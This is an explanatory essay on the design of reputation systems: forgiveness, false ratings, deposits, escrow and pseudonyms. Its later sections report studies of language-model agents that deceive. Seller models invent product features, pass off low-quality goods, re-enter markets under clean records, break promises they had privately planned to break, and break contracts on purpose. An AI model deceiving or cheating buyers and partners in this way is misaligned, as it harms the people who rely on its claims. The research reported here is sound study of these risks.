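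Gentler starting values don't solve the problem. In another simulation, run with four different pairs of starting values for AER, a con-man cheated once in every 21 dealings. After 400 dealings, α had fallen to between 0.00002 and 0.00005 in every case, and β was almost −1.

These scores may have been meant to forgive little. In the story of the flour mill, a second baker, Alice, spots the confidence trick that fools the first. She cuts her order by 10 kg each time the mill cheats her, doubles the number of good deliveries she requires before raising it, and cancels the contract after five cycles. This is sensible if the mill is cheating on purpose, but if one batch in eleven is simply spoiled by rain, she loses a supplier whose flour is usually good.

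### What a designer loses with forgiveness

A designer who gives up forgiveness loses honest agents and also gives sellers less reason to stay honest. A seller that has cheated behaves well afterward because doing so will win back its customers. If recovery would take 408 sales and the seller expects to make only 200 more, it has no reason to try. It does better to cheat whoever will still deal with it, or to open a new account.

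A con-man can soon regain trust faster by opening a new account than by repairing its old one. With α at 0.1, a newcomer starts at 0 on AER's scale and reaches 0.6 after nine honest dealings, while repairing the score after a second cheat takes 13. So where agents can change names freely, AER's growing penalties stop mattering to a con-man after its first cheat. They still affect an honest seller that has printed its name on its packaging and can't easily change it.

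*A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (Gaur and Sharma, 2011) goes further than AER with newcomers. In this design, a new seller starts with a score of 0, and if it cheats a buyer before passing a low threshold, that buyer never deals with it again. If passing the threshold took ten sales, an honest seller with 2% bad outcomes would have an 18% chance of being banned by mistake. The design also makes rewards and penalties proportional to the value of each sale, which addresses value imbalance more directly.

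A wrongful ban matters less when the agent is easy to replace. Li and colleagues criticize defences that permanently block a language-model agent, partly because such models sometimes make things up even when they aren't malicious. When an agent's score falls too low, DynaTrust replaces it with a copy that has the same role and a clean record, but not the old agent's memory. The work can then continue even if the judgement was wrong. Human sellers can't be copied, so their market needs a rule that lets them recover.

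### False bad ratings

A rule that punishes accidents harshly also lets rivals damage an honest seller cheaply. Suppose a competitor buys five $40 cameras from the seller, receives them all and reports that none arrived. Under AER with the settings above, the seller needs about 570 good sales to undo five bad ratings in a row, because its score recovers at the slowest rate throughout. The competitor has spent $200 and can resell the cameras. Because the seller's α and β never recover, its next real accident will also do much more damage.

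Under TrustGuard with a plain history of five sales, the seller would be back above 0.8 after five good sales, if buyers gave it the chance. The competitor would have to attack repeatedly to keep the seller out of business. So the short memory that helps a con-man recover also limits the damage from a false accusation.

TrustGuard also requires both parties to exchange signed proof of a deal before it takes place, so nobody can rate a sale that never happened. A rival can still buy the goods and rate them dishonestly, so TrustGuard gives less weight to raters that appear unreliable. Srivatsa and colleagues first tried weighting each rater by its own trust score, but an agent can provide excellent service and still lie about its competitors.

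TrustGuard's preferred method compares the rater's past ratings with the buyer's own ratings of the same sellers. The rater's credibility is 1 minus the typical difference between the two, so a rater whose scores usually differ from the buyer's by 0.1 has a credibility of 0.9. TrustGuard then scales the raters' credibilities into weights that add up to 1. In simulations with 1,024 agents, even a few colluding liars badly distorted both the plain average and the average weighted by trust scores, while the comparison method stayed effective with many liars. But the method relies on sellers that both the rater and the buyer have rated, and there may be few of these in a market where most buyers deal with a seller only once.

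### Penalties that allow for error

A rule can also reduce the penalty when the judgement may be wrong. *IPEK* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) applies this to cars that warn one another about road events such as accidents and potholes. A malicious car might report potholes correctly to earn trust and then hide a serious accident, so IPEK increases rewards for more serious events and increases penalties even more.

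Two false reports about the most serious events lower a car's score from the starting value of 0.5 to below 0.1, and five correct ones bring it back to 0.5. For the least serious events, the same fall takes 29 false reports and the recovery takes 20 correct ones. The penalty rate is 1.8 to 4.95 times the reward rate, depending on the event. Unlike AER's, this ratio doesn't grow with each mistake, so an honest car's score stabilizes. If 5% of its reports are wrong, the score settles at about 0.91 for the least serious events and 0.79 for the most serious.

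IPEK also allows for the chance that the car giving the rating made the mistake. It assumes that a car at the scene of an event is almost never wrong, while a car just close enough to see it is wrong 10% of the time. If both the reporting car and the car rating it were that far away, IPEK reduces the penalty by 36%. Online markets could do something similar, such as penalizing a seller less when the courier admits losing a parcel.

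A central authority combines the cars' ratings and gives less weight to any car that regularly differs from the median. An honest car should disagree with the others only about the few cars it has caught lying, whereas a colluding attacker disagrees about many. But IPEK applies this test to a car only if, in that round, it has rated at least three others that each received ratings from at least three cars. A rival that attacks a single competitor would keep its full credibility, although its ratings would still count only in proportion to its own trust score.

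In simulations with up to 25% attackers, IPEK wrongly flagged 0.9% to 15.5% of honest cars, depending on the attack, while the beta score wrongly flagged 7.8% to 49.7%. So a rule that punishes bad conduct more than it rewards good conduct need not be worse for honest agents if it considers how serious and how certain each offence is. But IPEK detected attackers more slowly than the beta score, and it did less well against on-off attackers when there were many of them. When attackers also colluded to give false ratings, IPEK and the methods compared with it all failed once attackers made up more than about a third of the cars.

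## Limits on what a trusted account can take

No way of weighting past ratings can deter an agent in its last deal, when it has no later business to lose. An agent that can change its name is almost as hard to deter, because it loses at most the time and money needed to build a new record.

Suppose a seller opens an account in the camera market and sells its first two cameras at cost to attract buyers. Its beta score rises to 0.75, above the threshold of 0.7. It then takes $40 for a third camera, ships nothing and opens another account. If it keeps doing this, it averages $13.33 a sale, compared with $10 for an honest seller. Discounting old ratings doesn't help, because every rating on the account is recent and the seller never uses the account again.

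A designer can instead limit what an account can take, hold money that a cheat would forfeit, or make new names expensive.

### Counting larger sales for more

The plain beta score hardly falls when a seller with fifty good ratings for $40 cameras steals $4,000. If each rating counts in proportion to the price, the theft counts as 100 bad ratings and the score falls to 51/152, or 0.34. The seller would then need 185 honest $40 sales to get back to 0.7.

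The buyer has still lost $4,000, since the score falls only afterwards. Weighting by value protects only later buyers, so it doesn't deter a seller that planned to leave anyway. It also lets one good rating on a large sale raise the score a lot. An honest $4,000 sale counts as 100 good ratings, enough for the seller to cheat on 43 sales of $40 cameras in a burst. Two accounts with the same owner could fake that sale and pay only the site's commission. The operator therefore has to verify prices and charge enough commission to make fake sales unprofitable.

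### Caps and Basic Trunits

A cap on deal size limits the loss before it happens. The cap has to apply to the combined value of a seller's open orders, or the seller could take many orders at the maximum size before the first bad rating arrived.

Basic Trunits, one of the five models in Kerr and Cohen's simulated market, limits the value of the orders a seller can have open at once. Kerr's thesis, *Toward Secure Trust and Reputation Systems for Electronic Marketplaces*, describes it in full. Each seller has a balance of trust units, and the market operator locks some of them for every sale. If each unit covers $5, a seller with 20 units can have up to $100 of orders open. A $50 sale locks 10 units. If the buyer is unhappy, the seller loses those units and has 10 left, enough to cover $50. If the buyer is satisfied, the seller gets the 10 units back plus a premium. With a 20% premium, it then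 has 22 units, enough to cover $110.

Small sales therefore can't support a much larger theft. After five honest $1 sales, the units that covered them have grown enough to cover $6.

The growing balance gives a seller a reason to wait before cheating. A seller that can cover $100 and has a 25% profit margin could steal $100 now. If it makes an honest sale first, it earns $25 and can then steal $120. Waiting is better if there will be another sale and the seller's patience is above 0.625. After ten honest sales at the maximum size, the seller can steal $619, and after twenty, $3,834. If the cap never stops growing, the seller with the best record can steal the most when it leaves.

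Kerr and Cohen (2007) prove in *Towards Provably Secure Trust and Reputation Systems in E-Marketplaces* that under Basic Trunits, a profit-maximizing seller never cheats if seven conditions hold. The conditions include that sellers act alone, buyers report honestly, and a seller can always make another honest sale. For any finite series of sales, they calculate that the seller will finish by cheating with all its remaining units.

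In the simulated market, Basic Trunits limited value-imbalance attackers to 35.3% of an honest seller's profit. Re-entry attackers made 291.7% of an honest seller's profit, partly because Kerr and Cohen gave every new account free units. Kerr's thesis advises against free starting units unless the operator can establish who the sellers are, but a newcomer without units can't make the sales needed to earn them.

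A seller that stays in the market can exploit what Kerr and Cohen call surplus trust. Suppose it can supply only five cameras a week at $40 each. These sales lock 40 units, and the seller gets back 48 if all five buyers are satisfied. It needs 40 for next week's honest sales and can use the other eight to cheat a sixth buyer. Doing this every week raises its weekly profit from $50 to $90. With a 20% premium, Basic Trunits thus allows one cheat for every five honest sales of the same size, much like a full-history average with a threshold of 0.83. A smaller premium would allow fewer cheats, but newcomers would take longer to build up their business.

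Commodity Trunits, the proposed solution to both surplus trust and exit cheating, lets sellers trade their units. If a unit that covers $5 of goods sells for $6, a departing seller with 10 units makes $60 by selling them and only $50 by cheating. If the operator bought the units, it would probably lose money, because a seller could buy 100 units from it, earn 900 more through honest sales and then sell all 1,000 back. Sellers could trade with one another instead, but honest sales keep adding to the supply, so nothing guarantees that the price stays above $5.

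### Escrow

With escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the outcome is known. A seller that doesn't ship the goods isn't paid, even if it is making its last sale or using a new name.

The protection is weaker when a cheat can fool the buyer. Suppose the seller ships a worthless box that costs it almost nothing, and the buyer detects the fraud with probability d before the escrow holder releases the money. The seller then expects to make (1 − d) × price by cheating, compared with price − cost by being honest. Escrow alone deters cheating if

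d ≥ cost / price.

Escrow removes the incentive to cheat on a $40 camera that costs the seller $30 only if buyers detect at least three out of four frauds. It has no effect when the harm stays hidden until after the money is released, as could have happened with the email package that secretly copied users' messages.

Escrow also lets a buyer receive a camera, claim it never arrived and try to get the money back, so someone has to settle such disputes. Gatta and colleagues describe an escrow system for software agents in which an evaluator decides whether to pay the provider or refund the client. The system fails if the evaluator is dishonest or can't judge the work. The theft at the darknet market Evolution shows that whoever holds the money can also steal it.

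Under escrow, an honest newcomer in the camera market doesn't have to prove itself, but it has to wait for its money. If it sells one camera a day and buyers take 14 days to confirm delivery, the escrow holder always has about $560 of its revenue, which a new business may find hard to do without.

### How large a deposit must be

With a deposit, the seller gets paid at once but forfeits money if someone proves that it cheated. If g is the extra profit from one cheat, d the chance of proof and F the amount forfeited, the seller gains g and expects to lose d × F. Cheating doesn't pay if

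d × F ≥ g, or F ≥ g / d.

The camera seller saves $30 by shipping nothing. A $30 deposit is enough to cancel that gain if cheating is always proved, but the deposit must be $60 if cheating is proved half the time and $3,000 if it is proved once in a hundred times. Deposits are therefore expensive where cheating is hard to prove. In an example from Kerr's thesis, a seller charges $100 for an item that costs it $60, and risks a $50 deposit. The deposit is too small, because the seller makes $50 by cheating and losing the deposit but only $40 by being honest.

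The deposit must also cover every open sale. If buyers need 14 days to discover they've been cheated and the seller makes one sale a day, it can cheat 14 buyers before anyone complains. Even if every cheat is certain to be discovered eventually, the deposit has to be 14 × $30, or $420. The seller mustn't be able to withdraw it before the last buyer has had time to complain. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) therefore keeps deposits locked for a fixed time after a provider asks to withdraw.

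A deposit large enough for one deal may be too small for a long series of them. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies providers that run language models for customers and could save money by secretly using a cheaper model. The system reruns a random sample of requests, and a provider caught cheating loses a fraction of its remaining deposit.

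Suppose cheating saves $1 a day, the chance of being caught is 1% a day and a provider that is caught loses 20% of its deposit. By the formula for a single deal, a $500 deposit is enough, because the expected loss is 1% of $100, or $1 a day. But once the provider has lost $100, the expected loss on the remaining $400 is only $0.80 a day, which is less than cheating saves, so a provider that always cheats comes out ahead in the long run. The deposit would have to be $519 if the provider values a dollar tomorrow at $0.95 today, and $599 if it values it at $0.99. As that value approaches $1, the required deposit grows without limit.

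For three existing services, Shang and colleagues calculate that this kind of cheating would raise a provider's profit by 1.5% to 8%, even though the deposits pass the test for a single deal. Expelling providers whose deposits fall below a minimum hardly helps, because by then they have made most of the gain. Taking the whole deposit the first time cheating is proven solves this problem, and in the example a deposit of only $100 would then be enough. Another way to keep the full amount at risk is to bar a penalized provider until it tops up its deposit, as *A Repeated-Game Framework* does.

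The larger the deposit, the more an honest seller loses when wrongly convicted. If a referee correctly identifies 90% of cheats but also convicts 5% of honest camera sellers, cheating raises the chance of losing the deposit by 85 percentage points. The deposit then has to be about $35 to deter cheating, and an honest seller loses an average of $1.76 a sale to mistakes, more than a sixth of its profit.

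An established seller that plans to stay would lose future business as well as its deposit if it were proven to have cheated, so a smaller deposit can deter it. *AME* (2026), a framework for paying contributors in generative AI markets, makes this trade-off explicit. In the camera market, if buyers can prove half of all cheats and a proven cheat costs the seller $20 in future profit, the deposit can fall from $60 to $40. But a seller about to leave has no future profit to lose, so the operator must still require $60 from it. A discount for good records therefore weakens the protection against exit cheating unless the operator knows who is leaving.

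Gatta and colleagues find that deposits make honest business more expensive and can lead agents to put less effort into their work. Kerr's thesis points out that if forfeited deposits go to the buyer, the buyer gains by making false complaints, and if they go to the operator, the operator gains from bad ratings.

### Why newcomers pay for other people's cheating

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, ask how much cooperation is possible when anyone can get a new name for free. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Players can look up everything done under a name.

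Players with permanent names can deter cheating by refusing to cooperate with anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. But if new names are free, a player can defect, gain 1 and return as a newcomer. Players could all threaten to stop cooperating forever after a single defection, but then one mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

The alternative is to treat newcomers badly. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, a newcomer cooperates with an established player, who defects in return with probability q. Each such defection costs the newcomer 2 and gains the established player 1. In a large population, a newcomer meets an established player with probability 1 − α, and an established player meets a newcomer with probability α. Being established is therefore worth 2(1 − α)q + αq, or (2 − α)q, more per round than being new. A player that has just gained 1 by cheating loses this amount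 if it is still in the game next round, so the smallest q that deters cheating satisfies

(1 − α)(2 − α)q = 1.

If a tenth of the players leave each round, q is about 0.58. A newcomer then loses an average of 1.05 in its first round. It can later recover about 0.06 a round by mistreating newcomers itself. A player that stays for the average time recovers about half of its loss, and one that leaves after a single round recovers nothing. Deterring cheats therefore leaves honest newcomers worse off, especially those who stay only briefly.

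The average payoff over all players and rounds is 1 − α/(2 − α), or 0.947, instead of 1. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Any equilibrium must leave newcomers sufficiently worse off than established players, and the least wasteful way is to transfer some of the newcomers' payoff to established players. Making newcomers start with small deals, as a rising cap does, wastes more because neither side gains from the restriction.

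In the camera market, a newcomer could establish itself by selling its first three cameras at cost, giving up $30 in profit, as much as it could gain by cheating once. A seller that kept cheating and changing its name would then average $10 a sale, the same as an honest seller.

An entry fee serves the same purpose as a deposit without requiring anyone to judge who has cheated. But a single fee affects rich and poor agents differently. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a tenth of the players leave each round, and wealthy players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones do. The fee would have to be about 111 to deter wealthy players from cheating, but a poor player can expect to gain at most 10 from the game and so wouldn't join. High fees also keep out well-meaning agents, according to Such.

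Friedman and Resnick prefer to let each person have one permanent name per market. An intermediary checks who the person is and uses a blind signature to sign the name without seeing it. Traders can then treat anyone without a signed name as untrustworthy, while newcomers with one pay no dues. This requires an issuer that can tell people apart, and Such writes that this may be unrealistic in some settings, such as networks of simple sensors. Permanent names also don't prevent exit cheating, which Friedman and Resnick leave out by assuming that players don't know when they will leave.

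| Measure | In the last deal | Against re-entry | Cost to an honest newcomer | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings weighted by value | No effect | No effect | One expensive accident can ruin its score | Verified prices |
| Rising cap | Limits the loss | Limits the loss per account | Small orders at first | An operator that tracks open orders |
| Escrow | Deters | Deters | Later payment | A trusted holder and faults that show in time |
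| Deposit | Deters if locked long enough | Deters | Money tied up | A trusted holder and proof of cheating |
| Dues or entry fee | No effect | Deters | The dues or fee | Buyers who distrust newcomers, or a way to collect fees |
| One name per person | No effect | Prevents | Proof of identity | An issuer that can tell people apart |

### How accurate the judgements must be

Several of these measures depend on correctly judging whether an agent cheated. *Effective Usage of Computational Trust Models in Rational Environments* (Vu and Aberer, 2008) studies how accurate those judgements must be to restrain sellers that cooperate first and cheat later. A buyer uses a trust model to decide whether a seller's latest rating is truthful. If the buyer concludes that the seller cheated, the buyer publishes this finding. After k findings against a seller, nobody deals with it again.

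Let ε be the highest rate at which the trust model misjudges ratings, u the seller's smallest honest profit on a deal and v its largest extra gain from cheating. According to Vu and Aberer's theorem, if ε is below 0.5, the seller is honest in all but its last Δ deals, where

Δ = v / (u × [(1 − ε)^k − ε^k]),

rounded down, but at least 1. With one finding enough for a ban, the camera seller would cheat in its last three deals at an error rate of 10%, and in its last 15 at 40%. If it could also cheat on a $4,000 camera that costs $3,000, it might cheat at any point in its last 375 deals, even at 10%. Vu and Aberer suggest covering the final deals with a deposit of about Δ × v, which is $90 for the seller that would cheat in its last three. A trusted third party would return it when the seller leaves, unless buyers had caught the seller cheating.

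Vu and Aberer conclude that any trust model with an error rate below one half can keep long-staying sellers honest. But their proof omits the risk that an honest seller will be wrongly banned in a later deal. At an error rate of 40%, an honest camera seller would last only 2.5 deals on average and earn $25, while one that always cheated would earn about $67 before its ban. With this risk included, honesty is more profitable than cheating in the camera market only if the error rate is at most 20%. If a ban requires two independent findings, the limit rises to a third.

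They also argue that preventing sellers from returning under new names matters more than accuracy. The theorem doesn't prove this, because it assumes that banned sellers never return, but a small extension supports part of the argument. Suppose a banned seller can return at a cost of K and then trade as before. Cheating raises its chance of a ban from ε to 1 − ε, so honesty pays if

(1 − 2ε) × K ≥ v.

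If new names are free, K is 0, and cheating is more profitable than honesty even with perfect accuracy. At an error rate of 10%, returning has to cost the camera seller at least $37.50 for honesty to be as profitable as cheating, and an honest seller loses an average of $3.75 a sale to wrongful bans. At 20%, returning has to cost at least $50, and wrongful bans use up the honest seller's entire $10 profit.

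In Vu and Aberer's simulations, cooperation was high when sellers made an average of about 50 deals but dropped sharply when they made fewer than ten. With so few deals, the trust models had too little data to distinguish honest raters from liars, and the models' error rates rose above one half.

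## Reputation among language-model agents

The same person usually runs a human seller's account from one month to the next, so old ratings are at least evidence about the right seller. This is less certain when the seller is a program running on a language model. Such programs now hire and sell to one another, and call one another's tools.

### What changes when the agent is a model

Agents commonly find each other through two standards, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) points out that both let an agent list its skills and explain how to call them, but neither has a field for how often the results are right or what evidence supports the listed skills. The owner can replace the model behind a listing overnight, perhaps with a cheaper one, while the name, listing and old ratings stay the same.

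An owner can copy an agent at almost no cost and run a hundred copies under a hundred names, so re-entry and proliferation are even easier than for a human seller. Copies also make agreement less informative. Mittal notes that agents built from similar data and instructions often make identical mistakes, so five agents that agree may all be making the same one.

A model's skill also varies from task to task, and its answers can be fluent even when a task is beyond its ability. If three agents work in a chain, each is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, the final result is right only about 61% of the time.

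The raters may be models too. This makes it practical to collect a rating after every transaction, but an answer can contain text meant to influence the model reviewing it.

### Cheating or a new model?

Suppose a translation agent gets fifty good ratings and then ten bad ones. Its owner may have planned to earn trust with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one while charging the same price. Or the company that supplies the model may have updated it without warning, and the new version is worse at translation. The ratings are the same in both cases, so the beta score falls from 0.98 to 0.82 either way.

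A penalty can deter an owner from deliberately making an agent worse, because it can make the change unprofitable. It has little effect when the owner didn't choose the decline, and callers then need to find out quickly. The calculations by ElSalamouny and colleagues suit this second case, because they assume that conduct changes regardless of the score.

Tests can help distinguish a change of model from deliberate cheating. Mittal suggests sending an agent occasional challenges, tasks whose answers the caller already knows. An agent that starts failing both challenges and real jobs has probably changed models. If it passes the challenges and fails only on expensive jobs, deliberate cheating is more likely. But if an owner secretly moves every customer to a cheaper model, the agent will fail the challenges too, so challenges can reveal a change of model but not the reason for it.

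Mittal mainly proposes handling such changes by tying evidence to a version of the agent. For example, an agent would publish a claim, valid for thirty days, that version 3.2 has a reliability of 0.91 on a named benchmark and that its accuracy falls on long texts. A new version cancels the earlier evidence, and the agent has to prove itself again. This is more precise than a forgetting factor, which discounts old ratings even if the agent hasn't changed and still counts some of them after it has changed completely.

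A rule that cancels earlier evidence when an agent's version changes works only if someone notices the change. A caller can't inspect the model, and an owner who wants to exploit an old record has no reason to announce a new version. If the rule cancels all earlier evidence, an owner with a bad record can announce a new version and start over without changing names. A designer could prevent this by letting evidence of skill expire with the version while keeping proven cheating on the owner's record.

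This design is still only a proposal. Mittal's simulation doesn't query any language model, and its providers decide only whether to invest in reliability and what to advertise. Investment collapses when false claims are free and recovers when faking competence costs providers more than they gain from it. The simulation doesn't test the version rule, and it doesn't include providers that earn trust in order to exploit it.

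### Separate records for separate tasks

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record, or card, for each kind of work. Within a card, recent results and thoroughly verified results count for more. An expert's attempt to break a piece of software counts for more than an automated test, which counts for more than a scan of the code.

In an example used to illustrate AgentReputation, a client needs a security audit of a financial program that handles $10 million. The first candidate has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, plus ten security tasks that only automated scanners checked. The second has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and expert reviewers judged 85% of the audits successful. A single score would favour the first candidate. Under AgentReputation, the debugging records don't count, and the second candidate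 gets the job. The first could still be considered if it put up a large deposit.

Keeping a separate card for each type of job would stop an agent from earning trust on easy debugging jobs and using it to win a valuable audit, but not from doing thirty honest audits and then hiding a flaw in the thirty-first. Each card would also hold less evidence, making its score less certain. The second candidate's beta score for audits is about 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.07, while the first candidate's debugging score has a standard deviation of 0.01.

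Chishti and colleagues haven't tested the design. They give no formula for how much more an expert review should count, and they list measuring the strength of verification as an open problem. The two candidates are invented, and neither tries to cheat.

### Cairn's three-day half-life

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, have built a working system. Cairn lets agents look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and rate it afterwards. Its score is a beta score that forgets by the clock. When a rating arrives t days after the last one, Cairn first multiplies the totals of good and bad evidence, G and B, by

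2^(−t/3),

so that evidence loses half its weight every three days. A rating s between 0 and 1 then adds w × s to G and w × (1 − s) to B, where w is 1 for direct use and 0.5 if the rater only inspected the tool. Cairn also calculates a confidence,

c = (G + B) / (G + B + 3),

and reports

score = c × (G + 1) / (G + B + 2) + (1 − c) × 1/2.

Because low confidence pulls scores towards 0.5, a single rating can move a newcomer's score only from 0.5 to 0.46 or 0.54. This also lowers the scores of good agents that few others use. An agent that gets one perfect rating a day never scores more than about 0.72, while one that gets ten a day reaches 0.95. A fixed trust threshold of 0.8 would therefore permanently exclude the first agent.

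Chard and colleagues tested the score in simulations with several kinds of dishonest agent, using 5 instead of 3 in the confidence formula. The camouflaged agents gave a set number of correct answers and then only wrong ones, regardless of their score, so they didn't choose when to cheat. Cairn detected 95% of them within the simulated period and the rest in longer runs.

Detection didn't last, though. When agents chose partners with probability proportional to their scores, a detected agent got little work, and its bad ratings lost weight over time. Others then started using it again, got wrong answers and lowered its score once more. The result resembled cyclic cheating, even though the agent never did honest work to recover its score. By the formula above, an agent with 20 fresh bad ratings scores 0.10. If nobody uses it, its score rises to 0.37 after nine days and 0.48 after fifteen.

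The way agents chose their partners also affected how well Cairn identified liars. F1, the measure used, combines the share of liars that Cairn caught with the share of its accusations that were correct, and has a maximum of 1. It was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured high scores. It fell to 0.07 when they used only partners with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2, because suspected liars no longer received the work that would have produced more evidence. A strict threshold can still protect users, since an agent that nobody uses can't harm anyone, but it leaves the system unable to tell a liar from an honest agent that had a bad start.

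False ratings did little damage while the agents giving them were a minority. As those agents approached half of all raters, Cairn wrongly flagged nearly every honest agent.

Chard and colleagues ran a field test on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A language model rated about three comments from each of 5,000 agents. Its ratings had almost no correlation with the agents' popularity on the site (0.02 to 0.03). A second model rated 3,306 of the comments, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.85. That is good agreement, but models with similar training could share blind spots. A model given only a request and part of the result would also miss harm that appears in neither, as with the email tool that secretly copied users' messages.

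Warnings were also hard to find. When Chard and colleagues searched Cairn's records by describing a task, the tool that an agent had actually used appeared among the first five results 65% of the time. For tools with mostly bad ratings, the figure was only 34%, so an agent that finds no warning can't conclude that none exists.

### Penalties for invented product features

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the agents are language models that write product listings and can invent features, such as claiming that a jacket is waterproof. The platform can't check these claims and sees only buyers' complaints, some of them mistaken. Even when the models were told to be honest, 63% to 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure were false.

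Yang and colleagues propose a penalty called CARP. A seller's reputation r, between 0 and 1, recovers a little each round and falls by

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the rate of complaints, τ is the rate the platform forgives, and c sets the overall severity. In their market, λ was about 3.6 and τ about 0.075. A seller with complaints from 5% of buyers therefore pays no penalty. Above 7.5%, each further complaint costs a seller with a perfect reputation 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation of zero. In the plain beta score, by contrast, a long good record cushions the fall.

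The reasoning is that buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so each complaint probably represents more lies. Yang and colleagues assume this effect rather than measure it, and they simulate complaints under the same assumption, so a real market would be a harder test.

The comparison covered CARP and several other rules on four language models, in markets of 30 sellers that ran for five rounds. CARP gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with every model. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, 96% under a beta score or a recency-weighted score, and 89% under a version of CARP that forgave no complaints.

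The penalty protected buyers mainly by sending them to other sellers, and hardly changed what the models wrote. The models became more honest only when a fall in reputation also triggered a short reminder to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider recent changes. The reminder didn't mention honesty. In one version, it appeared only after a round that lowered their reputation score, and the models went back to inventing features whenever their reputation recovered.

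That looks like cyclic cheating, but the models need not have planned it, because the reminder disappeared when the score stopped falling, which is enough to explain the relapse. When the reminder stayed in place after the score first fell, the share of false features settled at 20% for Llama-3.3-70B and 16% for Gemma-3-27B, the two models that had lied most.

In a separate test, Yang and colleagues told the models to exploit the forgiven complaints by lying as much as they could without incurring a penalty. The models misjudged the limit and lied far too much, misleading 24% to 35% of buyers under CARP. The beta and recency-weighted scores contained them about as well as CARP did. A seller that calculated correctly would have misled only 2.3% of buyers and kept its good reputation. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may calculate better.

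### Reputation against contracts and mediators

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, asked whether reputation is the best way to get language models to cooperate at all. Six models played four games in which each player gains by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate, such as the prisoner's dilemma. The instructions were to maximize their own points. The researchers then added different arrangements to the games:

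- With repetition, a model met the same partner again and remembered what had happened.
- With reputation, it met a new partner each round and saw how that partner had acted in the last three rounds. A fuller version also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- With mediation, players could let a third party choose their moves by a rule that everyone knew in advance.
- With contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

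The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. Zero means that everyone defects, and 100% that everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% |
| Repetition | 59% |
| Mediation | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

In theory, all these arrangements can sustain full cooperation among rational players. Reputation failed largely because the models didn't reward good records. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one with no record, so there was little point in earning a good record. They did punish bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected.

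In the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when the language models saw fewer past rounds. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models handle long histories poorly, which is a different reason for keeping records short from those in the economic models. The evidence is a comparison of two, three and four rounds.

The game enforces contracts and mediation automatically, an advantage the table doesn't show. In a real market, someone has to hold the money or carry out the mediator's rule, as with escrow and deposits, while reputation needs only a record.

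These models defected without being scripted to, but the results don't show them building trust first. In two of the games, every model except Google's Gemini defected 50% to 100% of the time in the first round, before it had any reputation to exploit.

### Has a model built trust in order to exploit it?

No published experiment appears to show a language model earning a good record in order to exploit it, without being told to, though several experiments come close.

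The closest example with language-model agents is a simulated market in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A high-quality product cost the seller $4 and sold for $8, while a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. Passing off a low-quality product as high-quality earned the seller $6, compared with $4 for selling a real high-quality one. Sellers were instructed to maximize profit. They weren't told to cheat, but they were told that they could advertise any quality, and they were offered a way to re-enter the market with a clean record.

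On average, 26% of the units the sellers listed in each run were low-quality goods advertised as high-quality, and the sellers re-entered 10.6 times per run. In a second set of runs without warrants, the share of false listings was 13%.

The sellers cheated without being told to, but they weren't exploiting earned trust. The buyers had so much money that they bought everything on sale, whatever the seller's ratings, so a good record brought no extra business. In the second set of runs, sellers also produced far more low-quality goods in the first round (about 48 units) than in each later round (10 to 13 units), with no surge at the end.

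Lei and colleagues nevertheless report that every seller planned to cheat before leaving. They base this on a multiple-choice question they asked each seller in every round: whether it would switch to low quality to maximize profit if the market were about to close and its reputation would be deleted. Every seller answered yes. This shows that GPT-4o recognizes the logic of exit cheating when someone spells it out, but not that it would plan for it.

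The same experiment tested deposits. Sellers could attach a warrant to a product, and they lost $8 if a buyer proved that a claim of high quality was false. With a warrant, cheating earns less than honesty if buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims. False listings fell from about 46 to 14 per run when warrants were available. But in runs with messages about a price war, warrants made little difference. There were 8.0 false listings per run with them and 9.8 without.

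Other work shows models breaking their word deliberately. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five models play six games for ten rounds. In each round, each model wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then acted. Where broken promises were most common, more than 90% of them were already in the private plan. Some were harmless, as when Llama-4-Maverick said it would order an expensive meal on a shared bill and then ordered a cheap one.

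In most of the games, the rate of broken promises held steady or fell. The one exception was GPT-5.2 in a game where one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses. It broke 10% of its promises in the first round and 33% to 38% by the fifth, as it learned that others would make the sacrifice. Only 4.5% of its broken promises in this game appeared in its private plans, so it seems to have taken advantage of others' good behaviour as it went along, though one would expect the same pattern from an agent that builds trust and then uses it.

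Newer models also defect against partners that cooperate. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol acted as suppliers and broke contracts they had agreed to in up to 42% of games against a cooperative customer. In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning as customers, 93.6% of defections were classed as deliberate. These figures don't show whether a model kept earlier contracts to gain trust.

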